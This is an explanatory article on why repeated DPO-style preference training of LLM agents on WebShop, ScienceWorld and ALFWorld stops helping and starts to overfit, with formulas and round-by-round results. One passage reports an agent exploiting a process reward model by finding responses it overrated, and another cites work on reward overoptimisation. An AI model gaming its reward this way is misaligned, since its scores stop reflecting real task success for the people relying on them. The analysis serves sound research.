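# Why repeated preference training on an LLM agent's failures and successes stops helping and starts to overfit

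## The training loop and its parts

A language model agent is a large language model (LLM) that works through a task step by step, reading the result of each action before choosing the next. Developers can improve such an agent by letting it attempt a set of tasks, pairing each failed attempt with a successful attempt at the same task, and training the model to prefer the success. The improved agent then attempts the tasks again, producing new failures to pair and train on. The first round or two usually raise the agent's scores. Then the gains stop, and further rounds often lower performance, sometimes below its starting level. *Co-Evolving Agents* (Jung, Padhi and colleagues, 2025) attributes the limited gains to overfitting. The agent relies heavily on its own attempts, has only a small set of correct examples to compare them with, and ends up overfitting to that set.

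*Trial and Error* (Song, Yin et al., 2024) gave the loop the form that later papers build on and named it Exploration-based Trajectory Optimization (ETO). The paper appeared as a preprint in March 2024 and at the ACL conference that August. Most of its experiments used Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from 2023, so ETO matters now as the origin of the method, and its scores are far below those of current agents.

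### A purchase, a trajectory and a reward

In one example from *Trial and Error*, an agent must buy a hair growth treatment "in the color 3pc" for less than $40 from WebShop, a simulated online store. Here "3pc" is evidently a three-piece set that the seller has listed as a colour. The agent searches for "hair growth treatment 3pc", opens a three-piece cream set priced at $15.99, and buys it immediately, reasoning that the product is already a three-piece set and needs no further choice. It scores 0.5 because it never selected the "3pcs" option. After ETO training, the same model runs the same search and opens the same product, but selects that option before buying and scores 1.0.

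A trajectory is the full record of one such attempt, including its instruction, actions and observations. An observation is the text the environment returns after an action, such as a page of search results. In ETO, every action also includes a short written thought, so the trajectory contains both the agent's mistaken reasoning about the three-piece set and the click it led to. When the attempt ends, the environment assigns a reward between 0 and 1, where 1 means full success.

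WebShop calculates its reward by formula. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, define it as

$$r = m \cdot \frac{n_{\text{met}} + p}{n_{\text{asked}} + 1}$$

Here $n_{\text{asked}}$ is the number of attributes and options requested in the instruction, and $n_{\text{met}}$ is how many of them the purchase has. The term *p* is 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 if it is not. The fraction is the share of requirements that the purchase meets, and the factor *m* lowers the score when the agent buys the wrong kind of product. Yao and colleagues give the example of a shopper who wants waterproof sneakers with soft soles, in black and blue, for under $90. These are four requirements, so an agent that buys the right sneakers but doesn't select the colour scores three quarters.

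An expert trajectory is a stored successful or high-scoring attempt by a person, a search program or a stronger model. Song and colleagues used all three sources. For WebShop, they combined a few human demonstrations with GPT-4 purchases that scored above 0.7. ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory, comes with programs that generate solutions, and ALFWorld, a simulated household, comes with demonstrations that Song and colleagues describe as human. Where a demonstration lacked written thoughts, GPT-4 added them afterwards.

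Training usually begins with behavioural cloning, which is supervised training to imitate these expert trajectories. The model assigns a trajectory *e*, given the task instruction *u*, the probability

$$\pi_\theta(e \mid u) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(a_j \mid u, a_1, o_1, \ldots, o_{j-1})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with its current weights $\theta$, $a_j$ is the action at step *j* together with its thought, and the $o$ terms are the observations so far. Only the actions contribute factors to the product. The observations come from the environment, so the model takes them as input but isn't trained to predict them. Cloning adjusts the weights to make the experts' actions more probable. However, the model trains only on situations that an expert reached, so it gets no training on the consequences of its own mistakes.

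### The loop

ETO goes on from cloning to use those mistakes. The whole procedure runs as follows.

1. Clone the experts. Song and colleagues trained for three epochs, an epoch being one pass through the data.
2. Freeze a copy of the current agent. This copy is the reference model, against which the next training stage measures change.
3. Let the current agent attempt every training task once. These are the same tasks for which the expert trajectories exist.
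4. Put each attempt beside the expert trajectory for that task and compare rewards. The trajectory with the higher reward becomes the chosen side of a pair and the other becomes the rejected side. If the rewards are equal, as when both attempts succeed, discard the pair.
5. Train the agent on the remaining pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), again for three epochs but at a tenth of the learning rate used for cloning.
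6. Go back to step 2 with the newly trained agent.

Steps 2 to 5 make up one round. Song and colleagues settled on two rounds for WebShop and ScienceWorld and one for ALFWorld.

The two hair-treatment purchases show an agent before and after training. A training pair looks similar but has an expert's purchase on the better side. The pair doesn't have to include a perfect success. Some of the WebShop experts scored only a little over 0.7, and when the agent beats such an expert, the rule in step 4 makes the agent's own trajectory the chosen side. In ALFWorld, where an attempt either succeeds or fails, a successful expert trajectory can be paired only with a failure.

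Each round has a new agent, a new reference model and new attempts, but the tasks and expert trajectories stay the same. Song and colleagues contrast this with DAgger, an older imitation method in which an expert supplies further demonstrations for the cases where the learner failed. ETO needs nothing more from the expert after the start, which limits the resources it needs. *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* (Xiong, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports that training on WebShop took one hour for cloning and two and a half hours for ETO, on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors.

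The cloning stage is hard to leave out. Song and colleagues skipped it and ran the loop on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using pairs of the model's own better and worse attempts. Its average WebShop score fell from 17.9 to 12.5 out of 100. When they first fine-tuned the model on its own successful attempts, the score rose to 48.4, and ETO then raised it to 51.2. Preference training seems to need a model that can already do a fair part of the task.

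### The loss

DPO is the work of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, who designed it for chat models and human judgements. Applied to trajectories, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta(e_w) - \Delta(e_l))\big)\big]$$

where the change $\Delta$ for any trajectory *e* is

$$\Delta(e) = \log \pi_\theta(e \mid u) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(e \mid u)$$

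The symbols stand for the following:

- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the pairs from the current round.
- $u$ is the task instruction, $e_w$ the chosen trajectory and $e_l$ the rejected one (*w* for win, *l* for lose).
- $\pi_\theta$ is the agent in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the frozen reference model.
- $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 and turns zero into one half.
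- $\beta$, or beta, is a setting that scales how strongly training holds the agent near the reference model.

The chosen reward, $\Delta(e_w)$, is the change in the chosen trajectory's log probability since the round began. It is different from the environment's reward. $\Delta(e_l)$ is the same measure for the rejected trajectory. The margin is $\Delta(e_w) - \Delta(e_l)$, which the loss multiplies by beta. At the start of a round, the agent and the reference model are identical, so every margin is zero and the loss on each pair is log 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss by increasing the margins.

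Suppose that after some training the log-probability of the chosen side has risen by 5 and that of the rejected side has fallen by 15, so the margin is 20. With beta at 0.1, the sigmoid receives 2 and returns 0.88. Rafailov and colleagues show that a pair's effect on the weights is proportional to how wrongly the model still ranks it, which here is one minus 0.88, or 0.12. With beta at 0.5, the sigmoid receives 10 and the error is about 0.00005, so the pair has almost stopped affecting the agent. With a higher beta, pairs therefore stop changing the agent sooner, and it stays closer to where it began the round. Song and colleagues set beta to 0.1 for WebShop and ScienceWorld and to 0.5 for ALFWorld. Rafailov and colleagues also found that a version of the method that didn't weight pairs by their ranking error could make a language model degenerate.

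The margin is a difference, and the loss depends only on its value, not on how it arises. A margin of 20 can mean that the success has become more probable, or that both trajectories have become less probable and the failure's log-probability has fallen by 20 more than the success's.

The formula comes out of a standard aim in reinforcement learning, which is to earn as much reward as possible while paying a penalty, scaled by beta, for drifting from the reference model. That problem has an exact solution. The ideal agent takes the reference model's probability for each trajectory, multiplies it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where *r* is the reward, and divides by a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues turned this around to express the reward through the probabilities:

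$$r(u,e) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(e \mid u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e \mid u)} + \beta \log Z(u)$$

The constant $Z(u)$ is impractical to compute because it sums over every possible trajectory, but it depends only on the task. In the Bradley–Terry model, a common model of choice, the probability that one item beats another is the sigmoid of the difference between their rewards. Both trajectories in a pair share a task, so $Z(u)$ cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, leaving the expression inside the loss. The developers need no separate reward model, and the agent does not have to produce new attempts while its weights are changing.

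ETO differs from the original recipe in how it builds preference pairs. In Rafailov and colleagues' pipeline, the reference model writes both answers and a person picks the better one. In ETO, the choice is based on results from the environment, and the preferred answer usually comes from an expert, whose way of writing may differ from the agent's. Cloning reduces that difference. Rafailov and colleagues similarly recommend training the reference model on the preferred answers first when the model that produced the preference data is unavailable.

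The loss also ignores the size of the reward gap and uses only which side of a pair scored higher. A purchase scoring 0.9 against one scoring 1.0 therefore gets the same weight as a total failure against a perfect success. Step 2 resets the reference model, so all margins return to zero at the start of each round. Beta restrains how far the agent moves within a round, but nothing in the loss keeps the third-round agent close to the agent produced by cloning.

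### The environments

Most of the evidence on the loop comes from four simulated text environments. *WebShop* has about 1.18 million real products from Amazon and 12,087 written shopping instructions, of which ETO uses a fraction. The agent can search, click through pages, select options and buy.

*ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) tests elementary science by having the agent carry out experiments, such as boiling a substance or building a circuit to find out whether a fork conducts electricity. It has 30 tasks with up to 1,400 variations each, set in ten connected locations. The score rises from 0 to 1 as the agent reaches subgoals, such as turning on the stove. Song and colleagues dropped two tasks with very long solutions.

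In ALFWorld, the agent does six types of household chore, such as cooling a potato and putting it in the microwave. It receives a reward of 1 if it completes the chore and 0 otherwise. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) divides the test tasks into a seen set, in rooms from the training tasks with the objects rearranged, and an unseen set, in rooms the agent has never visited.

ScienceWorld results are also labelled "seen" and "unseen", but the distinction is looser. Song and colleagues used the benchmark's development split as seen and its test split as unseen, where an agent trained to boil water might have to boil lead. But according to Wang and colleagues, the development split also contains substances, animals and plants absent from training.

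In InterCodeSQL, the agent answers questions by querying a database. Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues built it in *InterCode* (2023) from Spider, an existing collection of questions and database queries. The reward measures how much the records the agent retrieves overlap with the correct ones, with a deduction for records in the wrong order. The ETO experiments did not include InterCodeSQL, but Xiong and colleagues adapted it and added it to the comparison later in 2024.

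| Environment | Training tasks | Test tasks | Average expert turns | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 1,938 | 200 | 4.9 | Graded |
| ScienceWorld | 1,483 | 194 seen, 241 unseen | 14.4 | Graded |
| ALFWorld | 3,321 | 140 seen, 134 unseen | 10.1 | Binary |
| InterCodeSQL | 1,500 | 200 | At most 10 | Graded |

The first three rows give Song and colleagues' figures, and the last row gives Xiong and colleagues'. Other papers use the same environments with somewhat different numbers of tasks, so small differences between scores from different papers mean little. Xiong and colleagues trained on 1,624 WebShop tasks and 2,851 ALFWorld tasks. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025), which follows the ETO setup, lists 1,824 and 3,119, and it lists 211 unseen ScienceWorld tasks instead of 241.

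### What the loop gained

Song and colleagues report the average reward on a scale of 100. The table compares the cloned Llama-2-7B-Chat agent before and after ETO. The InterCodeSQL row comes from Xiong and colleagues, who kept ETO's best round.

| Test set | After cloning | After ETO | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 63.1 | 67.4 | 2 |
| ScienceWorld, seen | 67.4 | 73.8 | 2 |
| ScienceWorld, unseen | 53.0 | 65.0 | 2 |
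| ALFWorld, seen | 60.0 | 68.6 | 1 |
| ALFWorld, unseen | 67.2 | 72.4 | 1 |
| InterCodeSQL | 54.9 | 57.2 | Best round |

These scores are the loop's peak. In Song and colleagues' own experiments, further rounds did not steadily improve the scores and eventually lowered them.

The gains are real, but the evidence for some is stronger than for others. The 12-point gain on unseen ScienceWorld tasks is the most convincing. Song and colleagues repeated that comparison with two other models and found gains of 11.0 points for Llama-2-13B and 10.3 for Mistral-7B. Much of the ScienceWorld improvement is partial credit, however. The share of unseen tasks that ScienceWorld counts as completed, which does not require a full score, rose only from 73.5% to 78.2%. On WebShop, the share of perfect purchases rose from 33.0% to 37.5%, or from 66 to 75 of the 200 test tasks. The ALFWorld gain on unseen tasks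 is seven more chores out of 134. Chance alone could move a success rate near 70% by about four points on a test of that size, and Song and colleagues give no error ranges, so this result is weak evidence by itself.

Song and colleagues provide better evidence that the failures contribute something that more imitation would not. They compared ETO with rejection sampling fine-tuning, which adds the agent's own successful attempts to the expert trajectories and repeats the cloning on the combined set. That method scored 63.6 on WebShop, 54.3 on unseen ScienceWorld tasks and 66.4 on unseen ALFWorld tasks, hardly different from plain cloning. With a single attempt at each test task, the ETO agent also did better in all three environments than the cloned agent did with the best of ten attempts. PPO, an online reinforcement learning method, beat cloning on WebShop but fell below it on the other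 two.

Scores have since risen considerably. In *From History to State*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size, by cloning followed by online reinforcement learning. It made a perfect purchase in 76.8% of WebShop tasks, about twice ETO's rate, and completed 89.6% of unseen ALFWorld tasks. Some of that difference comes from the newer base model and some from a hand-built program that tracks the agent's progress and reports it at every step, so the comparison does not isolate the training method.

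The basic loop of cloning, collecting failures and training on preferences is still in use. *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a version that starts with an agent fine-tuned on successful trajectories and searches the agent's failed attempts for steps where a different action would have changed the outcome. The method then trains the agent on those steps with DPO and can be repeated in rounds, as in ETO.

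## What happens to performance over successive rounds

Song and colleagues tested how many rounds of ETO were worth running by training for more than the one or two rounds used for their main scores. On WebShop and ScienceWorld, the first two rounds raised the average reward. Further rounds brought no steady gain, and scores began to fall after the third. On ALFWorld, only the first round helped, and the agents from rounds two and three scored below the cloned agent they had started from.

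Song and colleagues attribute the decline to the fixed set of tasks and expert trajectories, which limits the number and variety of pairs the loop can build. In their account, the agent first learns from its mistakes but later overfits to the contrasts in the pairs it sees repeatedly. They add that ALFWorld's all-or-nothing reward makes repeated training even harder. Their explanation is plausible, but they ran no experiment to test it.

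A fall in performance in round three could come from the number of rounds or simply from repeated passes over the same text, because the two rise together. The agent makes three passes during cloning and three more in each round, so if it keeps failing a task, it has trained on that task's expert trajectory twelve times by the end of round three.

*Bridging the Capability Gap* (2025) separates the effects of repeated rounds and extra training passes in a different system, which has one model for planning and another for turning plans into actions. Training the two models jointly improved the scores in each of three rounds. A baseline that trained them separately for the same total number of passes, up to five, did not improve consistently and sometimes got worse, which the paper attributes to overfitting. Extra passes can therefore hurt performance in a way that rounds of joint training avoid.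 This doesn't settle what went wrong in ETO, because the two systems differ too much.

### Five rounds of IPR

Xiong and colleagues published the most complete round-by-round scores. Their method, Iterative step-level Process Refinement (IPR), adds comparisons of single steps to ETO's comparisons of whole trajectories. They used it to train Llama-2-7B for five rounds. The scores are average rewards out of 100, and the ALFWorld row covers only unseen chores.

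| Environment | After cloning | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 60.2 | 63.6 | 63.7 | 68.2 | **71.3** | 68.1 |
| InterCodeSQL | 54.9 | 56.6 | 58.2 | 59.2 | **61.3** | 57.9 |
| ALFWorld | 67.2 | 68.7 | 70.2 | **74.7** | 73.5 | 71.4 |

IPR peaks later than ETO, in round three or four. By round five, its scores have fallen 3.2 to 3.4 points from their peaks. That is about half of its earlier gain on InterCodeSQL and less than a third on WebShop. IPR still scores above the cloned agent in every round, unlike ETO on ALFWorld.

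Performance improves unevenly from round to round. On WebShop, the second round added only 0.1 points, but the next two together added 7.6 points. A developer who stopped after the second round because it brought no clear gain would have missed most of the improvement.

The ALFWorld row also bears on Song and colleagues' remark about all-or-nothing rewards. With the same environment reward, IPR improved for three rounds and ETO for one. However, IPR scores a step by having an agent finish the task five times from that point and averaging the results, which turns a yes-or-no outcome into a graded one. All-or-nothing rewards may well have hurt ETO, but they do not by themselves prevent a second or third useful round.

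Xiong and colleagues say the late decline "might be attributed to overfitting" from too much exploration of the training set. In their discussion of limitations, they point to the small amount of training data and suggest using GPT-4 to write more tasks. They don't report testing either proposal.

### How firm the declines are

The drops in the table are small compared with the noise in the measurement. A test score is an average over a sample of tasks, and its standard error (SE) is the typical distance between that average and the result on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. For scores between 0 and 1 with mean $\mu$, the spread is widest when every task scores exactly 0 or 1. With *n* tasks this gives an upper limit:

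$$\text{SE} \le \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{n}}$$

At the peak score of 0.713 on WebShop's 200 test tasks, the standard error is at most 3.2 points. The limit is 3.4 points for InterCodeSQL's 200 tasks and 3.8 points for the 134 unseen ALFWorld chores. Each of IPR's drops is therefore about one standard error, well within the range of chance.

A proper test would need more than this formula. The difference between two scores would be about 1.4 times as noisy as either score if their errors were independent, but both rounds face the same tasks, so some of the error cancels. WebShop purchases also often earn partial credit, which lowers the true noise further. But the formula accounts only for the choice of test tasks. Training the same round twice would produce somewhat different agents, and that variation adds to the noise.

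A drop in all three environments is better evidence than a drop in any one. All three scores fell from round four to round five, which would happen one time in eight if another round were as likely to raise each score as to lower it. Comparing round five with the peak gives weaker evidence, though it looks more impressive. If all five rounds were equally good, round five would still score below the best round four times in five in a single environment, and about half the time in all three.

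ETO's results strengthen the case for a late decline, especially the drop on ALFWorld, which is larger than any in the IPR table. The two sets of results aren't fully independent, because the papers share a base model, two environments and two authors. Together they make a late decline likely, but they don't establish its size or the round in which it starts.

The rises are on firmer ground. IPR's 11-point climb on WebShop is more than three times the largest possible standard error of either score.

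But those peaks are probably somewhat too high. Xiong and colleagues report the best round for both IPR and ETO, and Song and colleagues' main scores are also peaks. The best of several noisy scores is likely to be a lucky one. If five rounds were equally good and each score had an independent error of 3.2 points, the best score would be about 3.7 points too high on average. The real bias is smaller because the rounds share test tasks. Still, 3.7 points is about the size of the published drops, and an inflated peak also makes the decline after it look steeper. The cloned agent has only one score, so its result isn't inflated this way.

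The choice of round also affects comparisons between methods. IPR's best WebShop score is 3.9 points above ETO's best, but its round-five score is only 0.7 above.

*PGPO* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also plots performance over successive rounds, this time with error bands over five trials. Its method, also called PGPO, has the agent write a short plan in pseudocode before it acts, and then trains on preferences in rounds. PGPO, ETO and IPR all improved at first and then got worse. The paper's main comparison gives ETO and IPR scores for WebShop and ALFWorld that match Xiong and colleagues' to the decimal, so the ETO and IPR curves may not be a fresh replication, but the PGPO curve is new evidence of the same pattern.

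PGPO's performance peaked within four rounds on every base model that Cao and colleagues tried, but how it changed from round to round differed a good deal between models. The right number of rounds for one model is therefore a poor guide for another. Unnecessary rounds also waste time. On WebShop, Cao and colleagues report that each round took 1.5 hours for ETO, 3.2 for PGPO and 4.5 for IPR.

The agent's own trajectory beat the expert's most often in the round when the agent scored best on the test. This suggests that wins over the expert and test scores move together, but it doesn't explain the decline, since a better agent would beat the expert more often whatever the reason for its improvement.

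### Loops that keep improving for longer

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) reports improvement in all three rounds of training in the same ALFWorld environment. A behavior-cloned Llama-3.2-3B agent completed 64.9% of the unseen chores before the first round, then 73.9%, 85.8% and 88.1% after successive rounds. This rise from 87 to 118 of 134 chores is far larger than chance would produce. The last round added only three chores, and Choudhury suggests that the small model had reached its limit. There was no fourth round, so a later decline remains possible.

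Each round of this method has three stages:

1. The current agent collects 10,000 trajectories on the training games. The value of an action is the average outcome of all the trajectories that passed through it.
2. A second model, called a process reward model, learns to predict these values.
3. The agent trains with an online form of DPO. It writes new candidate responses during training, and the reward model ranks them to form the pairs.

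The training games stay the same from round to round, and the reference model is reset to the previous round's agent, as in ETO. Neither feature, then, is enough to cause a decline within three rounds. ETO lacks this experiment's constant supply of new responses on both sides of the preference pair. That difference fits Song and colleagues' explanation, although the two experiments also differ in base model, volume of data and source of the preferences.

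Performance can still decline within one of Choudhury's rounds. In one run, the success rate started to drop after 400 training steps, falling from 82% to 70%, while the reward model's scores on validation data kept rising. The agent had found responses that the reward model overrated. Training a new reward model on the latest agent's trajectories reduced the problem and let the next round make progress.

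*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found something similar in simulations of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training chat models. The simulations did not involve agents. Over successive rounds, the retrained reward models came closer to the true preferences, and the models trained on them exploited their errors less. Improvement began to level off after three rounds.

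Several other agent papers report plateaus instead of marked declines. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) trained agents over four rounds on tasks that include negotiating a deal. Returns improved over several rounds in most of the six environments, without collapse. Once the agents nearly always reached an agreement, further progress depended on the quality of the deal, and performance could level off or slip slightly. The paper also selected the best round more carefully than the ETO and IPR comparisons did. It used returns during training to pick the round and then tested that agent on held-out cases, so the choice of round does not depend on a lucky test score.

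Room for improvement also appears to matter in *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026), which trains agents on written critiques of their attempts instead of preference pairs. A second round improved every model on WebShop, by 5.3% on average and by 10.9% for Nemotron 3 Nano 4B. On airline and retail tasks from another benchmark, Nemotron gained nothing from the second round, while two small Gemma models gained 1.6% and 3.1%. Two rounds are too few to reveal a later fall, but they show that the same model can stop improving in one environment after one round and keep improving in another.

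*Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (Cao, Sathe and colleagues, 2026) describes Progress-Aware Distillation (ProD), the loop closest to ETO in this group. In each round, a small model reattempts the training questions, and the loss trains it to favour a stored GPT-4.1 trajectory over the new attempt. The penalty is stronger when the attempt is wrong or keeps repeating earlier actions. Cao, Sathe and colleagues followed Llama-3.2-3B for four rounds on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems that the agent solves by writing and running code.

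| | After cloning | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (%) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 61.2 | 62.1 | 61.0 |
| Repetition score | 0.678 | 0.568 | 0.346 | 0.345 | 0.348 |

These results are on mathematics, so they don't transfer directly to shopping or household tasks. The fall in accuracy in round four is about eight problems out of 770, less than one standard error, so the results show a plateau but no clear decline. The second row suggests why the gains stopped. It measures how closely each turn resembles an earlier one, and the method is designed to correct this repetition. The score fell sharply for two rounds and then stopped falling, and most of the improvement in accuracy came in those same two rounds.

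Like ETO, ProD keeps its expert trajectories and questions fixed, but its performance does not collapse over four rounds. This may be partly because its loss keeps a term for imitating the teacher. When Cao, Sathe and colleagues removed that term and used the same penalty strength for every pair, results became unstable, and for two of the three models they tested, the agent could end up worse than with plain cloning. They tested only a single round, so this does not show that the term prevents decline in later rounds.

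The longest series of training rounds comes from Cho, Bonadiman and colleagues (2026), in *Supplement Generation Training for Enhancing Agentic Task Performance*. They trained a small helper model, Qwen3-1.7B, to write hints for a larger model whose weights stay fixed. A hint becomes the chosen example in a preference pair if the larger model solves the task with it, and the rejected example if the larger model fails. The tasks are database queries, data-science code and exam-like questions, so the study tests the training loop on single answers, not in a multi-step environment. Scores peaked in round five, then fluctuated through round ten without passing that level, which Cho and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

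The apparent trend over Cho and colleagues' first five rounds also depends on the summary measure. They average the percentage improvement across ten combinations of benchmark and larger model. A plain average of the ten accuracies gives a flatter trend.

| | No hints | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average relative gain (%) | – | 10 | 10 | 16 | 14 | 21 |
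| Average accuracy (%) | 44.8 | 47.1 | 46.6 | 48.2 | 48.1 | 48.9 |

More than half of the 21% comes from a single combination, in which accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, rose from 2.5% to 5.3%. That is about twelve more correct answers on a test set of about 430 questions. In the plain average, over half of the total improvement comes from round one, and the later rounds add small gains with two small setbacks. Round five is still the best by either measure, but the relative gains alone make the later rounds look much more helpful than they were.

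### A decline caused by wrong labels

Repeated DPO on chat models can produce a sharper fall. *TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) tests a remedy that blends earlier models into the reference model. For the baseline, Fu and Xue trained Llama-3.2-3B with DPO for three rounds on helpfulness conversations. The rate at which a judge preferred the model's answers to GPT-4.1-nano's, corrected for length, peaked at 28.7% in round two and fell to 23.4% in round three.

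Fu and Xue's result resembles the ETO pattern, but they had deliberately swapped the chosen and rejected answers in some of the pairs, 10% in their standard setting. They also varied that share, this time measuring the win rate against the model's answers from before preference training.

| Share of pairs swapped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 |
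| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 |

With correct labels, the model improved in every round. With 10% or 30% of the pairs swapped, it improved once and then declined. With more pairs swapped, it declined from the start. Errors carry over between rounds because each round's model becomes the next round's reference model and generates the next round's answers.

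Three rounds of DPO with a freshly reset reference model therefore need not reduce performance, at least on chat data. Fu and Xue built new pairs from the model's own answers in each round, whereas ETO reuses the same expert trajectories. Wrong labels are also less likely to explain the decline in ETO, because WebShop and ALFWorld assign rewards by fixed rules. A purchase can score well after a clumsy search, but success and failure labels should rarely be swapped. The declines in ETO and IPR probably have another cause, and the pairs themselves are the first thing to check.

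## Why the supply of useful pairs runs out

A round of ETO can run short of useful training material because it produces fewer pairs than the round before, or because its pairs repeat earlier ones or add little to what the agent has learned. All three problems follow from four design choices. Song and colleagues kept the training tasks fixed, stored one expert trajectory per task, let the agent attempt each task once per round, and discarded every task on which both the agent and the expert succeeded. Each choice saves money or labour and does little harm in the first round.

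### How many pairs remain

The number of pairs falls quickly as the agent improves on ScienceWorld, which has 1,483 training tasks. If every stored expert trajectory earns full marks, a task yields a pair only when the agent's single attempt earns less, so a round with *N* tasks and a success rate of *s* yields at most $N(1-s)$ pairs. At a success rate of 75%, close to the 75.3% that Jung and colleagues measured for ETO's attempts, about 370 pairs remain. At 85%, about 220 remain. The agent trains on the pairs three times in batches of 32, so a round at 85% success updates its weights only about 21 times.

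A growing share of the remaining pairs also comes from tasks that the agent fails every time. The table includes 150 tasks that the agent fails in every round, a number assumed for illustration.

| Success rate on training tasks | Pairs | Weight updates in the round | Share of pairs from the 150 hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 742 | 70 | 20% |
| 75% | 371 | 35 | 40% |
| 85% | 222 | 21 | 68% |

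The agent's occasional mistakes on easier tasks also mostly go unseen. If its actions are partly random and it solves a task nine times in ten, a single attempt per round exposes a failure in only one round out of ten. Ten attempts in the same round would expose at least one failure with probability $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%. Jung and colleagues also used a single attempt because, they say, long trajectories take a lot of compute.

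Discarding joint successes is hard to avoid with DPO, because the loss requires one side of each pair to be better than the other. But discarding them removes solved tasks from that round's training. The loss then doesn't reward the agent for continuing to solve those tasks, and if the agent loses the ability to solve one, it can return as a pair only in the next round.

The number of pairs doesn't fully explain when the gains stop. ALFWorld has 3,321 training tasks, so an agent that succeeded on 75% of them would still produce about 830 pairs, more than twice as many as on ScienceWorld. Yet ETO improved for only one round on ALFWorld and for two on ScienceWorld. The content of the pairs probably matters at least as much as their number.

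### The same pairs return

When the agent fails a ScienceWorld task in three successive rounds, the chosen side of all three pairs is the same stored expert trajectory, which the agent already imitated during cloning. Unless one of the agent's attempts beats an expert's, no round adds chosen text that wasn't in the cloning data. The 150 hardest tasks in the example would yield 450 pairs over three rounds but only 150 different successes.

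Only the failures in the pairs can change from round to round, and they may change little. Jung and colleagues describe an ETO agent that has to grow a lemon in ScienceWorld. It plants the seeds in pots of water, then waits and issues invalid commands, and ends with a score of 0.25. After training, it fails in much the same way and scores 0.25 again. A second pair from this task would combine the same expert trajectory with nearly the same mistake. Because each round resets the reference model, the repeated pair would start the round with as much weight as a new one.

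The agent's temperature setting can add to the repetition. Temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses each word. At zero, the model always chooses the most probable word, so ten attempts at the same task produce ten copies of the same trajectory, as long as the environment also responds the same way. Each state then yields at most one failure, and the agent can't produce a different one until the next round of training changes its weights.

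Xiong and colleagues generated pairs for IPR at a temperature of zero. Their method restarts the agent from successive steps of the expert trajectory, which gives it more states to fail from, but at that temperature each state supplies at most one failure. Song and colleagues used a temperature of zero for testing and don't specify whether they also used it in the ordinary exploration phase.

### Which tasks the pairs come from

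A task that the agent always fails can still be useful for training, because the expert trajectory shows a solution. If the agent learned that solution, the task would drop out of the next round's pairs. When a task still produces a pair in round three, the agent is still failing it after cloning and two rounds of comparison with the same success, so the loop keeps selecting pairs that have already failed to help.

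Pairing an agent's failed attempt with an expert's successful one may also not show what went wrong. Song and colleagues acknowledge that ETO treats a failed attempt as wrong from its first action, although the mistake may come later. When the two attempts have little in common, the pair doesn't show which of their many differences caused the failure.

*Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) gives some reason to doubt how well training on persistent failures generalizes. It examines agents that learn only from failed attempts and keep the lessons in an external store. They were better at repairing failures they had observed than at building abilities that transferred to unseen tasks. The parallel with ETO is loose because these agents had no expert solutions to learn from.

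Some methods take both sides of a pair from the model's own attempts, so a problem supplies a pair only if the model gets it right in some attempts and wrong in others. Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained models this way on mathematics and programming problems in *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*. As the model improves, more problems become too easy to produce wrong answers, while the hardest still produce no correct ones. The moderately hard problems, which Jiao and colleagues consider the most useful, become fewer each round.

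The difference from ETO is easy to calculate. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *k* attempts include both a success and a failure with probability

$$1-p^k-(1-p)^k$$

ETO instead compares one attempt with a stored success, which gives a pair with probability $1-p$.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance of a pair in ETO | Chance of a pair from ten of the model's own attempts |
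|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.8% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% |

In ten attempts per task, the model succeeds at least once on nearly all the tasks it can sometimes do and on few of the rest. ETO's stored expert trajectories keep the supply of pairs from running out completely, but those pairs come largely from tasks that the agent can almost never do.

### Evidence from mathematics

Results on mathematics problems fit the idea of a shrinking supply. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) trained a model for four rounds on a fixed set of problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. Accuracy rose from 55.6% to 81.6%, with successive gains of 17.5, 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5 points. The gains shrank partly because fewer errors were left to fix, but each round also removed a smaller share of the remaining errors: 39%, 18%, 14% and then 3%. The paper links the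 slowdown to the fixed number of problems.

In the same paper, doubling the number of pairs in a single round raised accuracy from 73.1% to 74.8%, while a second round with the updated model reached 78.0%. New attempts by the updated model helped more than extra attempts by the old one, which supports repeating the loop as long as the new attempts really are different.

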